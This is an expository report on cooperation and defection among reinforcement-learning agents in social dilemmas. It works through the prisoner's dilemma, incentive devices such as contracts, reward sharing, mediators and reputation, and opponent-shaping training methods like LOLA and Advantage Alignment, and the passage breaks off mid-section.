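# Robust training and incentive design as remedies for defection by learning agents

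## Why agents that learn from their own rewards come to defect

A learning agent is a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical score, its reward. When several agents share an environment and each has its own reward, they often learn behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than they could have been. For example, each takes a little more from a common stock because doing so raises its own reward, until the stock runs out and all their rewards fall. Researchers call the selfish choice in such a situation defection. They have proposed two broad kinds of remedy: training the agents differently or with different partners, and changing the payoffs or rules that the agents face. How well either works depends on why the agents defect, and there is more than one reason.

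### Basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives rewards and learns to repeat the actions that were rewarded. It learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent has observed to the probabilities of its actions. The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward for each agent. Each agent maximises the sum of its future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values closer to 1 give future rewards more weight.

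Under independent learning, also called naive learning, each agent maximises its own reward and treats its partners (all the other agents, helpful or hostile) as part of a fixed environment. A set of policies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if all do so. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent case in which crawlers gathering training data competed to download from small code-hosting websites, and their combined traffic knocked some of those sites offline.

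### The prisoner's dilemma, worked through

The smallest social dilemma has two agents and two actions. In each cell below, the first number is Agent 1's reward and the second is Agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Agent 1 cooperates with probability p and Agent 2 with probability q. Weighting each cell by its chance gives Agent 1 an expected reward of

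2pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 2q.

Agent 1 controls only p, and the slope of its reward in p is −1 for every value of q. A learner that follows the gradient changes its policy in whichever direction raises its reward, so it will always lower p. Because the game is symmetric, Agent 2 always lowers q.

If both agents start with a one-half probability of cooperating, they earn 1.5 each. Each then changes its probability by 0.1 per step to raise its own reward. In every step, Agent 1's own change adds 0.1 to its reward, while Agent 2's identical change subtracts 0.2 from it. After five steps both probabilities are zero and both agents earn 1, whereas mutual cooperation would have paid 2. Neither agent ever made a change that lowered its own reward, given what the other was doing. Gradient ascent can cycle forever, but *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated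 General-Sum Games* (2013) shows that if both players' policies converge, they converge to an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in this game is mutual defection.

(Many papers in this field print the same table with 3 subtracted from every entry, as *LOQA* (2024), a paper on a related training method, does. Subtracting a constant changes no slope, so their results carry over.)

Agents in the prisoner's dilemma have two motives to defect, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) call greed and fear in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Greed applies when the partner cooperates, because defecting earns a reward of 3 and cooperating earns 2. Fear applies when the partner defects, because defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Some dilemmas contain only one of these motives. The prisoner's dilemma contains both, so defection is the better choice in a single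 round whatever an agent believes about its partner.

### Repetition helps, but learners miss the good outcomes

Cooperation can become an equilibrium if the same agents meet repeatedly and can remember what happened. For example, an agent playing grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects forever. Against this policy, steady cooperation yields a total discounted reward of 2/(1 − γ), while defection yields 3 immediately and 1 in each later round, for a total of 3 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good when γ is at least one half. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, point out that agents without memory cannot punish a defector, so permanent defection remains the only equilibrium however long the game lasts.

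When agents remember past rounds, the problem is that the game can have many equilibria. The folk theorem, a family of classical results, shows that a long enough repeated game supports nearly any reasonable division of payoffs at some equilibrium, and always defecting remains an equilibrium. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) lists three symmetric equilibria for agents that remember one round: always defect, grim trigger, and Pavlov, which cooperates if both agents made the same choice last time and defects otherwise. Whether Pavlov is an equilibrium depends on the payoffs. It returns to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, so it deters defection only if γ exceeds the gain from exploiting a cooperator divided by the difference in payoff between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the table above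 that ratio is exactly 1, so Pavlov is not an equilibrium.

The slope from the worked example gives a good idea of which equilibrium learners reach. Let r be Agent 2's degree of reciprocity, the amount by which it is likelier to cooperate after Agent 1 cooperated than after Agent 1 defected. In the long run, an extra round of cooperation loses Agent 1 one unit but brings r extra rounds of cooperation from Agent 2, worth two units each, so the slope changes from −1 to 2r − 1. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive the general rule that a gradient learner moves towards cooperation only if its partner's reciprocity exceeds the payoff the learner gives up by cooperating divided by the payoff its partner gains. For these payoffs the threshold is one half. A partner whose two response probabilities start at random exceeds this threshold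 one time in eight. An agent with an untrained partner therefore usually learns to defect at first, and as it defects more indiscriminately, its own reciprocity falls, which teaches its partner to defect too.

In experiments reported in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), independent learners that started from random policies came to defect with high probability. Over 50 training runs, their average reward was close to that of mutual defection. Noisy gradient estimates cannot explain this result, because the learners received the exact gradient of their long-run reward.

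Defection is common but not inevitable. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners, all playing one another, with the same cost-to-benefit ratio as here. When all learned at the same speed, the population ended in permanent defection, but when their speeds varied widely, it reached generous tit-for-tat, which repays cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. This happened because the slow learners kept reciprocating while forgiveness collapsed around them, and later there were enough of them to turn the slope positive for everyone else. An isolated pair still ended in defection, even with random noise added to its learning.

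Bertrand and colleagues proved another exception for Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. If the starting estimates are optimistic enough, defection brings less reward than the agents estimated, so they try cooperating and can end up playing Pavlov, provided the payoffs allow it. The proof covers an agent playing a copy of itself, with one shared table of estimates that updates for both sides together. It does not guarantee the same result for two separately built programs.

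Even memoryless Q-learners sometimes cooperate. Waltman and Kaymak analysed agents that almost never explore and that try an action less often the worse it looks. Such agents settle on cooperation if the gain from replacing mutual defection with mutual cooperation is more than twice the loss from cooperating with a defector rather than defecting too. The payoffs in the table above fail this test, because the gain is 1 and twice the loss is 2. With payoffs of 0, 1, 9 and 10 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, both agents were cooperating at the end of at least 48 of 50 runs at every learning rate tried. But if the agents instead try random actions at a small fixed rate, the same analysis predicts defection whatever the payoffs. A designer who controls one agent but not its partners can't rely much on results this sensitive to starting values and exploration rules.

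### An environment that will not hold still

The third cause is that the agent's partner is also learning. The standard guarantees for reinforcement learning assume an environment whose rules do not change. A learning partner violates this assumption, because the reward for an action reflects a policy that the partner may later abandon.

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested a range of Q-learners against tit-for-tat, the fixed policy of copying the partner's last move. All of them learned to play optimally against it, but all had difficulty when the partner was another Q-learner. Longer memories and longer periods of exploration helped. Waltman and Kaymak report that the learners with no memory always ended up defecting.

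Foerster and colleagues put the blind spot into a formula. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of the two policies and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for Agent 1's expected long-run reward. A naive learner with step size δ updates by

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁.

The formula holds θ₂ constant, so it leaves out how Agent 1's present behaviour will change what Agent 2 learns next. Yet in the worked example, the partner's cooperation adds twice as much to an agent's reward as the agent's own cooperation takes away. Reciprocity raises an agent's reward largely through this omitted effect, since punishing a defector usually lowers the punisher's reward at first and is worthwhile only if the defector learns from it.

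### From one move to whole patterns of behaviour

In a matrix game, cooperating is a single action, but outside one, an agent has to learn how to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to capture this. It plays out over many steps in a simulated world, and "cooperate" and "defect" are labels for entire policies. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. Independent learners became aggressive where apples were scarce and stayed fairly peaceful where they were plentiful. In a second game, Wolfpack, two hunters earn more by catching prey together.

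Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, because the harder skill is aiming at a rival in Gathering and coordinating a hunt in Wolfpack. More patient agents also defected more in both games. This seems at odds with the repeated-game calculation above, where a high γ makes cooperation possible. In Gathering, it is probably because shooting a rival brings a reward only later, so an agent must be patient to discover it.

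Two successors, Cleanup and Harvest, have become common test environments, each with five agents. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) describe both in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river, slows the growth of apples and eventually stops it. Each episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow until an agent leaves the field to clean the river. Cleaning earns that agent nothing directly, while the agents who stay behind eat the apples.

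In Harvest, by contrast, agents cooperate by leaving apples uncollected. An apple is more likely to regrow when more uncollected apples are nearby. The chance per step is 5% with three or more nearby, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. A patch stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. In both worlds, agents can also fine one another, which takes 1 from the reward of the agent imposing the fine and 50 from the reward of the agent fined.

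To check that these worlds are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained agents in altered versions that forced some of them to cooperate or to free-ride, and compared what each type earned as the number of cooperators changed. Ordinary self-interested learners failed to reach good outcomes in either world. Delay makes the problem worse because the apple arrives at once, while the damage comes much later and is spread over everyone, so an agent has trouble connecting the two even when the damage falls on itself.

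### Changing the learner or changing the game

We can use the slope to understand both kinds of remedy. If a rule imposes a fine f on every defection, the slope for Agent 1 becomes 2r − 1 + f, and Agent 1 gets more reward by cooperating than by defecting when that is positive.

One family of remedies changes r without changing the payoff table. It trains agents to reciprocate, which gives their partners a reason to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues did this by adding the missing term to the learning rule. Their approach is now called opponent shaping, meaning training that takes into account how an agent's behaviour changes what its partners learn. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, kept ordinary learning rules and varied the training partners instead.

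The other family, incentive design, works on f. It changes payoffs or rules so that self-interested agents do best by cooperating. Here, a fine above 1 would make cooperation the best choice even for an agent whose partner never reciprocates. Designers can also use contracts or mediators. A contract is an enforced agreement to transfer reward between agents depending on what they do, and a mediator is a third party with a published plan that acts for the agents who choose to delegate to it. All of these tools need someone who can observe conduct and enforce the terms, whereas a training remedy needs access to the agents while they learn. In an open system with many owners, a designer may have neither that power nor that access.

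### Why unconditional cooperation fails

An obvious shortcut is to reward each agent for the total. In the worked example, the two rewards add up to 2 + p + q, so the slope in p becomes +1 and both learners reach full cooperation. This can be a sensible choice for a closed team under one owner, although Hughes and colleagues note that it gets harder as the team grows, since each agent's reward then depends mostly on what others did.

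Such an agent does badly against a selfish partner. With p fixed at 1, Agent 1 earns 2q. The partner's slope is still −1, so q falls to zero. Agent 1 then earns 0, which is less than it would get from mutual defection, while the partner earns 3. Unconditional cooperation also fails to promote cooperation in general, because an agent that always cooperates has a reciprocity of zero and trains every learner it meets to exploit it. For this reason, Piche and colleagues, who found that independently trained language models also drift to defection, call for agents that stop cooperating when they have evidence that the partner is uncooperative.

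### How to judge a remedy

The most widely used measure is collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards, but it can be misleading. In the table above, mutual defection yields 2 in total and one-sided exploitation yields 3, so a method that made only one of two defectors cooperate would count as an improvement, even though the other agent would then exploit it. Hughes and colleagues therefore also track how equally the agents share the reward and, in Harvest, how late in the episode they are still collecting it.

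Exploitability is how much a selfish partner can gain at an agent's expense. Piche and colleagues measure it in a demanding way, by freezing the finished agent and training a new selfish learner against it. This measure is no use alone, because an agent that always defects is impossible to exploit but never achieves anything. In the simple game, tit-for-tat both earns well and resists exploitation. It earns 2 per round with another tit-for-tat agent and loses only the first round to an agent that always defects.

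Both numbers can still make an agent look better than it is if its partners come from the same training run, because agents that learned together may cooperate through habits that only they share. This is why agents are also tested with held-out partners, which they never met in training. Robust cooperation means cooperation that continues with unfamiliar partners without leaving the agent open to exploitation. A high collective return among agents trained together is weak evidence of it.

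## What can be proved about repetition, payments and delegation

A proof can cover every possible partner if its assumptions hold, while tests with held-out partners cover only those that researchers thought to build. Most proofs about social dilemmas show that some rule makes cooperation an equilibrium. A few show that cooperation becomes dominant, meaning that it gives an agent a higher payoff than defection whatever its partners do. Learning agents are much more likely to find a dominant action, because a learner that treats its partners as fixed can easily miss an equilibrium that depends on how they would respond.

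Each device below can be illustrated with the prisoner's dilemma from the worked example, in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

### Repetition

Suppose that after every round there is a chance δ that the same two agents play again. A later round counts only if it takes place, so δ can replace the discount factor γ in the earlier result for grim trigger. Neither agent then gains by defecting first if δ is at least 1/2. At that value the agents expect to play only two rounds. The threat to defect forever is also credible, because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation. The equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect, which means that no agent could gain by changing its policy from any point onward, even a point that play never reaches.

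Milder punishments deter defection only at higher values of δ. If the agents punish a defection for k rounds and then forgive it, a defector gains 1 at once and expects to lose δ + δ² + … + δᵏ, so the punishment works only if that sum is at least 1. Three rounds are enough when δ is at least 0.54, and two rounds are enough when it is at least 0.62. One round is never enough, which is why Pavlov fails at these payoffs.

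The agents must also not know which round is the last. If they do, both defect in that round, because defection can't be punished later. Since both will defect in the last round anyway, the threat of defecting there can't deter defection in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect in every round.

### Contracts and shared rewards

Now let the agents meet only once, under a contract that makes a defector pay t to a partner who cooperated. With p and q again as the two agents' chances of cooperating, Agent 1 pays t with probability (1 − p)q and receives it with probability p(1 − q), which nets out to t(p − q). Its expected reward is therefore

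1 − p + 2q + t(p − q),

and the slope in p is t − 1. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant. It does so by removing both motives for defection, since the charge cancels the gain from exploiting a cooperator and the compensation protects an agent whose partner defects. If both cooperate, nobody pays anything.

Reward sharing doesn't require anyone to define defection. Each agent keeps a fraction s of whatever it earns and hands the rest to its partner. Agent 1 then receives

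s(1 − p + 2q) + (1 − s)(1 − q + 2p),

with a slope of 2 − 3s. This is positive when s is below 2/3, so each agent has to give away more than a third of its reward.

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) measure a dilemma's difficulty by the largest share of reward that agents can keep. In their prisoner's dilemma, where the benefit is 3 instead of 2, agents can keep up to three quarters.

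### Why large groups have to share more

In a public goods game, each of n agents has one unit that it can keep or put into a common pool. Every unit contributed returns m to each agent, including the contributor. The game is a dilemma if m is less than 1 but n times m is more than 1.

Contributing a unit costs the contributor 1 − m and brings m to each of the other n − 1 agents. Suppose everyone keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The contributor then gets back (1 − s)m in total from the others' gains, and its slope is

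−s(1 − m) + (1 − s)m = m − s.

Each agent must therefore give away more than a fraction 1 − m of its reward. The usual version of the game multiplies the pool by a fixed number and splits it evenly, so m shrinks as the group grows. With a multiplier of 1.5 and three agents, m is 0.5 and each agent must give away more than half of its reward. With 30 agents, m is 0.05 and the share rises to more than 95%.

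This result depends on the multiplier being fixed. If each agent gets the same value from a contribution however many agents there are, as with free software, m and the share stay constant.

How much of its reward an agent can keep also depends on who affects whom. Willis and colleagues give the general limit under equal sharing as c/(c + d(n − 1)), where d is what cooperation costs an agent and c is the total benefit to others. They compare this with schemes in which agents choose whom to share with. Suppose the agents stand in a ring, and each one's cooperation costs it 1 and gives 2 to a single neighbour. If each agent shares only with the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, it can keep two thirds of its reward in a ring of any size.

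| Largest share an agent can keep | 3 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game, multiplier 1.5 | 50% | 5% |
| Ring, sharing equally with everyone | 50% | 6.5% |
| Ring, sharing with one neighbour | 67% | 67% |

An intermediate case is a circle in which everyone affects everyone, but the effect halves with each step of distance. With the same cost and benefit, the share an agent can keep falls towards one third as the circle grows, because it only has to pay its two nearest neighbours. Large groups are therefore manageable if most of the harm is local and the designer knows where it falls.

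Finding the best scheme is harder when the game has no such pattern. Willis and colleagues propose a method that checks every combination of actions, and the number of combinations doubles with each added agent. On a laptop, the method took 0.02 seconds for eight agents and 86 seconds for 17.

Some group problems also require agents to do different things. In one three-player example, the total reward is highest when exactly two agents cooperate. Equal sharing can't determine which two, since it treats all the agents alike. An unequal scheme can, but the agents must agree on the roles beforehand and can keep only 3/11 of their rewards. Cleanup also requires different roles, because somebody has to clean the river while somebody else picks apples.

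### Mediators and reputations

A mediator chooses actions for the players who delegate to it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) and gives the example of traffic routing, where drivers may follow a navigation system that coordinates those who do.

Suppose a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma publishes a plan to cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and to defect for the one that delegates if only one does. Delegating then gives an agent the same payoff as defecting if its partner acts for itself, and 2 instead of 1 if its partner also delegates. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting. If Agents 1 and 2 delegate with probabilities x and y and otherwise defect, each has an expected payoff of 1 + xy. The slope of this payoff in x is y, so Agent 1 has a reason to delegate whenever Agent 2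 sometimes does.

Under the equivalent plan for a large group, agents cooperate only if everyone delegates, so in a group of 30, a single holdout or faulty agent makes the other 29 defect.

Reputation can sustain cooperation between agents that don't meet repeatedly, because strangers can see each other's records. Under a rule called Standing, every agent starts with the label "good" and is relabelled "bad" if it defects against a good partner. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. An agent that defects against a good partner gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later encounter, so cooperation is again stable if the chance of another round is at least one half.

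In a record of past actions, an agent that punished a bad partner looks the same as one that exploited a good partner, unless the reader also knows who the partner was and what that partner had done before. Tewolde and colleagues' proof therefore requires complete histories, including those of past partners. With simpler records, they prove only a weaker result, in which agents may not want to carry out the threat to punish.

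### One theorem for all four devices

Theorem 1 of Tewolde and colleagues formalizes a structure that repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts share. If every player in a one-shot game strictly prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of that game, agents can reach the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium under a mediator or a contract. They can also do so under repetition or full-record reputation if the chance of another round is high enough. In each proof, the agents aim for the better outcome and fall back on the original equilibrium if anyone deviates.

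The theorem covers games with any number of players. The agents propose their own contracts or mediators and vote on them, so the theorem doesn't assume that anyone supplies a good one.

It establishes only that a good equilibrium exists. Everyone defecting and rejecting any contract on offer is still an equilibrium under all four devices. The slope of t − 1 rules out defection only when a contract is already in force. When a contract needs everyone's consent, an agent that expects the others to refuse gains nothing by accepting.

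An agent may also have a selfish reason to refuse the sharing scheme proposed by Willis and colleagues. They give the example of Chicken, where an agent wants to defect only if its partner cooperates. An agent that expects its partner to give way would earn 4 without the scheme and 3 with it.

So the theorem can't rank the devices, and when Tewolde and colleagues had language models play under each, the results differed widely.

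### When promises come from one side only

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies agents that can promise each other money without joint consent. Each player first announces binding payments that depend on what the players do, and then they play. Cooperation can still fail, even though information is complete and promises are free to make.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets −1. If each player promises the other 2 for cooperating, cooperation becomes the safe choice for both. But these efficient promises are not stable, because either player can gain by changing its own. If the first player instead promises its partner slightly more than 1 for each act of cooperation, including its own, it does best to defect while its partner cooperates,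 and it earns almost 3 instead of 2.

With two players, an outcome can be sustained only if each player receives at least its "solo payoff", the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. Here each player's solo payoff is 3, and no outcome gives both players that much.

Tewolde and colleagues summarise this as showing that one-sided promises fail in the prisoner's dilemma, which is too broad. Jackson and Wilkie also give a version with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, where the solo payoff equals the reward for mutual cooperation and promises do support mutual cooperation. The same holds for the payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 used above. A player could defect and bribe its partner to cooperate, but it would gain 3 and pay just over 1, so it would do no better than under mutual cooperation.

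One-sided promises fail whenever greed (what a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating against a cooperator) exceeds fear (what a player loses by cooperating instead of defecting against a defector). A player can then profit by bribing its partner to cooperate while defecting itself, because it gains the greed payoff and only has to cover the partner's fear. In the failing example, greed is 2 and fear is 1, while in the other two games both are 1.

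Jackson and Wilkie found that any outcome every player prefers to an existing equilibrium becomes achievable once there are at least three players. Each player can commit itself by promising to pay each of the others a large sum if it defects, and no single partner can afford to cancel that promise. Two players can get the same benefit by leaving a deposit with an outsider. However, if all the players but one can act together, they can cancel the remaining player's promises, and the problem from the two-player case returns.

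Jackson and Wilkie argue that the order of offers makes little difference, but *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that certain efficient outcomes survive more often when two players take turns. Cooperation between the players is not always welcome, because in Jackson and Wilkie's analysis the same kind of promise lets two competing firms keep their price at the monopoly level, at their customers' expense.

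### Testing the assumptions

Both thresholds depend on the payoffs, so the designer has to know the payoffs to calculate them. If a lone defector earned 3.5 instead of 3, the contract payment would have to exceed 1.5, and the chance of another round would have to be at least 0.6. A designer who is unsure of the payoffs can set the contract payment higher than seems necessary, because nobody pays it while everyone cooperates. The designer can't add a similar margin to repetition without control over how often agents meet.

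Fines and grim trigger both depend on observing actions accurately. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of defections and wrongly accuses 10% of cooperators. Defecting then raises the chance of a fine by only 50 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 2, instead of 1 under perfect monitoring, and cooperators lose an average of at least 0.2 per round to false accusations. Errors do much more damage under grim trigger. If the agents misread a move in 1% of rounds, cooperation lasts 100 rounds on average and then ends for good. Reward sharing avoids this problem because it requires observing only what agents earned. This is an advantage in environments like Harvest, where no single action counts as defection.

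**Enforcement.** An agent that has defected has an incentive to keep the money it owes. Willis and colleagues list ways to make it pay: courts, self-executing contracts on a blockchain, and programs that inspect one another before acting. Repetition and reputation need no enforcer, but they require agents to keep the same identity across rounds. Under Standing, newcomers start with a good reputation, so an agent that could take a new name each round would receive a payoff of 3 every time.

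**Transferable reward.** Contracts and sharing assume a currency that all agents value equally. If a transferred unit is worth only half as much to the recipient, the slope under sharing becomes −s + (1 − s), and each agent must give away more than half its reward instead of a third. This isn't a problem within a training run, because the designer can set the rewards to any value, but it becomes one when the agents work for different owners who want different things. Mediators, repetition and reputation avoid the problem because they don't move reward between agents.

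### What learners provably reach

The results above concern agents that already know the game. For agents that are still learning it, the most general proofs use regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round against the same moves by its partners. A no-regret learner's average regret per round falls to zero. Many standard algorithms have this property, and their total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

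In the plain prisoner's dilemma, every round of cooperation adds 1 to an agent's regret, because defecting against the same move would have given a payoff 1 higher. If total regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100, the agent has cooperated at most 100 times. No-regret learners that choose between the two actions each round must therefore stop cooperating almost entirely, even though repetition makes cooperation an equilibrium. Regret is calculated with the partner's moves held fixed, so it leaves out reciprocity, as the naive gradient does.

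With a contract payment of 2, every defection adds 1 to the agent's regret, so by the same calculation it defects at most 100 times in 10,000 rounds. This limit holds because the payment makes cooperation a dominant strategy, and it would not be guaranteed if cooperation were only an equilibrium.

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study whether an outsider can guide such learners to a chosen equilibrium when a game has several. The outsider observes play and can pay agents but not fine them. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that plays its part in the chosen equilibrium receives a small bonus α, plus 1 in any round when another agent fails to play its part. The extra payment covers whatever the agent could lose through the others' deviations, so playing its part becomes a dominant strategy, by a margin of α. As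 the learners settle into the equilibrium, the outsider stops having to pay this compensation and pays only the bonus.

Over T rounds, the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), so each falls by a factor of ten when T grows by a factor of 10,000. Total payments must still grow without limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed budget, some no-regret learners return to a worse equilibrium once the money runs out.

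The target of steering must already be an equilibrium, which excludes cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. To sustain cooperation there, the outsider would have to pay each agent more than 1 in every round forever. Steering is more useful when combined with another device, such as the mediator described above. With that mediator, delegating never yields less than defecting, so even a tiny bonus for delegating makes it the dominant strategy.

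Sequential games are harder to steer because the outsider sees only what agents did, not what they would have done in other situations. Zhang and colleagues show this with a version of the stag hunt, a game in which hunting stag pays best but only if everyone does it. When everyone hunts hare, paying an agent to switch is useful only in a situation that rarely arises. With n players, that payment must exceed roughly n/2, so no fixed cap per round works for every game. Steering becomes possible again if the cap can rise over time.

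These results apply to learners with a known regret bound and to games that the outsider knows in full. Neural-network agents that train independently in a simulated world usually have no known regret bound.

Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can reach Pavlov. Their proof is unusual because it covers agents that learn to reciprocate without any outside payment. It does not apply at the payoffs used here, but with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, Pavlov becomes an equilibrium once γ exceeds one half. Always defecting is a stable solution of the same learning equations, so the starting estimates determine which of the two the agents reach. Bertrand and colleagues saw similar cooperation in experiments with deep Q-learning, where a neural network replaces the table of estimates, but they did not prove that result.

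None of these theorems predicts which outcome two separately built neural networks will reach in a repeated game that supports both cooperation and defection. Even in a simple two-player stag hunt, Zhang and colleagues show learners without payments reaching the worst equilibrium from three of four starting points.

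## Experiments in small games with agents that account for a partner's learning

Theory does not settle what two separately trained learners will do, so researchers have run experiments, many of which use opponent shaping. A shaper still maximises only its own reward, but because its training accounts for the partner's learning, it can find behaviour that leads the partner to learn to cooperate.

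### LOLA: looking one learning step ahead

The first such method was LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, from Foerster and colleagues. A naive learner maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its reward against the partner's present policy. A LOLA agent instead maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

This is its reward after the partner has taken one naive learning step of size η. That step depends on θ₁, so the agent can influence it. When the steps are small, the new objective adds one term to the naive update:

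θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first factor in the new term is how much the agent gains when the partner's policy changes. The second is how much the agent's policy changes the direction of the partner's learning.

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the second factor is zero because the partner's slope is −1 whatever Agent 1 does. LOLA therefore reduces to naive learning and both agents defect.

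Memory changes this. Suppose Agent 1 cooperates with probability a after its partner cooperated and with probability b after its partner defected. If the partner cooperates in a fraction q of rounds, Agent 1 cooperates in a fraction b + (a − b)q of them, and the partner's average reward is

1 − q + 2[b + (a − b)q] = 1 + 2b + [2(a − b) − 1]q.

The partner's gradient now points towards cooperation when a − b exceeds 1/2, the reciprocity threshold from the start of the report. Agent 1 can increase this gradient by raising a or lowering b.

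The table below shows the LOLA update starting from a = b = q = 1/2, with δ = 0.1 and η = 0.25.

| Step | a | b | q | Partner's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.33 |

Without the extra term, a and b would both fall, because cooperating always lowers Agent 1's payoff. With the term, a rises and b falls quickly. The partner defects more at first, but after three steps its own gradient points towards cooperation.

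Foerster and colleagues ran the repeated game 50 times with exact gradients. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in 81% of cases and earned an average of 1.94 per round on the payoff scale used here, against 1.02 for naive learners. When the agents estimated gradients from sampled play, LOLA's figures fell to 66% and 1.83. Mixed pairs earned the following rewards.

| | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
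|---|---|---|
| Naive learner earns | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| LOLA agent earns | 1.72 | 1.96 |

An agent therefore earns more with LOLA whichever kind of partner it has. An agent that looked further ahead, assuming its partner was using LOLA, earned 1.83 against a LOLA agent, less than LOLA would have earned. Foerster and colleagues did not test LOLA against an adversary that searches widely for a way to exploit it, and they expected that such an adversary might succeed.

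Another experiment used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. Any coin is worth 1 point to whoever picks it up, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin was its colour. Naive learners took every coin they could reach. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they could read the partner's network parameters directly. The share fell to about 60% when they had to infer those parameters from the partner's behaviour.

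### What the successors repaired

LOLA assumes the partner is a naive learner, which is false when the partner also uses LOLA. A method called COLA removes this inconsistency by fitting a neural network that represents both agents' update rules, so that each rule correctly accounts for the other.

LOLA's results also depend on which parameters the programmer uses to represent the policy. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.9 and its reward rises by 1 per unit of that probability. If the parameter is the probability itself, a learning step with step size 0.1 raises it to 1. If the parameter is the log-odds of cooperating, as is common in neural networks, the same step size changes the probability by less than 0.001. A LOLA agent can therefore predict very different learning steps for partners that behave identically. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduced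 POLA, which is designed to give the same result with either parameter.

Both methods still differentiate through the partner's learning step, which requires second derivatives that take a lot of computation and are noisy when estimated from play. M-FOS avoids them by treating the sequence of games as one long reinforcement learning problem. One agent, the shaper, plays many episodes while its partner learns between them, and it is trained to maximize its total reward over all the episodes.

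LOQA assumes that the partner chooses an action more often the higher its estimated long-run value. It then works out how the shaper's behaviour changes those values, so it does not need to simulate a learning step by the partner.

Even with these repairs, the methods still need information about the partner. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that LOLA, COLA and POLA use the partner's payoffs and learning rule, and either its parameters or a model of its policy. M-FOS uses both agents' policies in matrix games, and LOQA needs estimates of the partner's values.

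### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in an ordinary training method. Their formula uses advantages. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse its long-run reward is than the average for that situation, and standard training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage A¹ₜ at step t with

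A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ · (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ) · A²ₜ.

The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done recently, with older steps counting for less. A²ₜ is the partner's advantage at the current step, so it is positive when what just happened was good for the partner. β sets how much shaping matters compared with immediate self-interest. The extra term favours actions that help the partner when the agent's recent results have been good, and actions that hurt the partner when those results have been bad.

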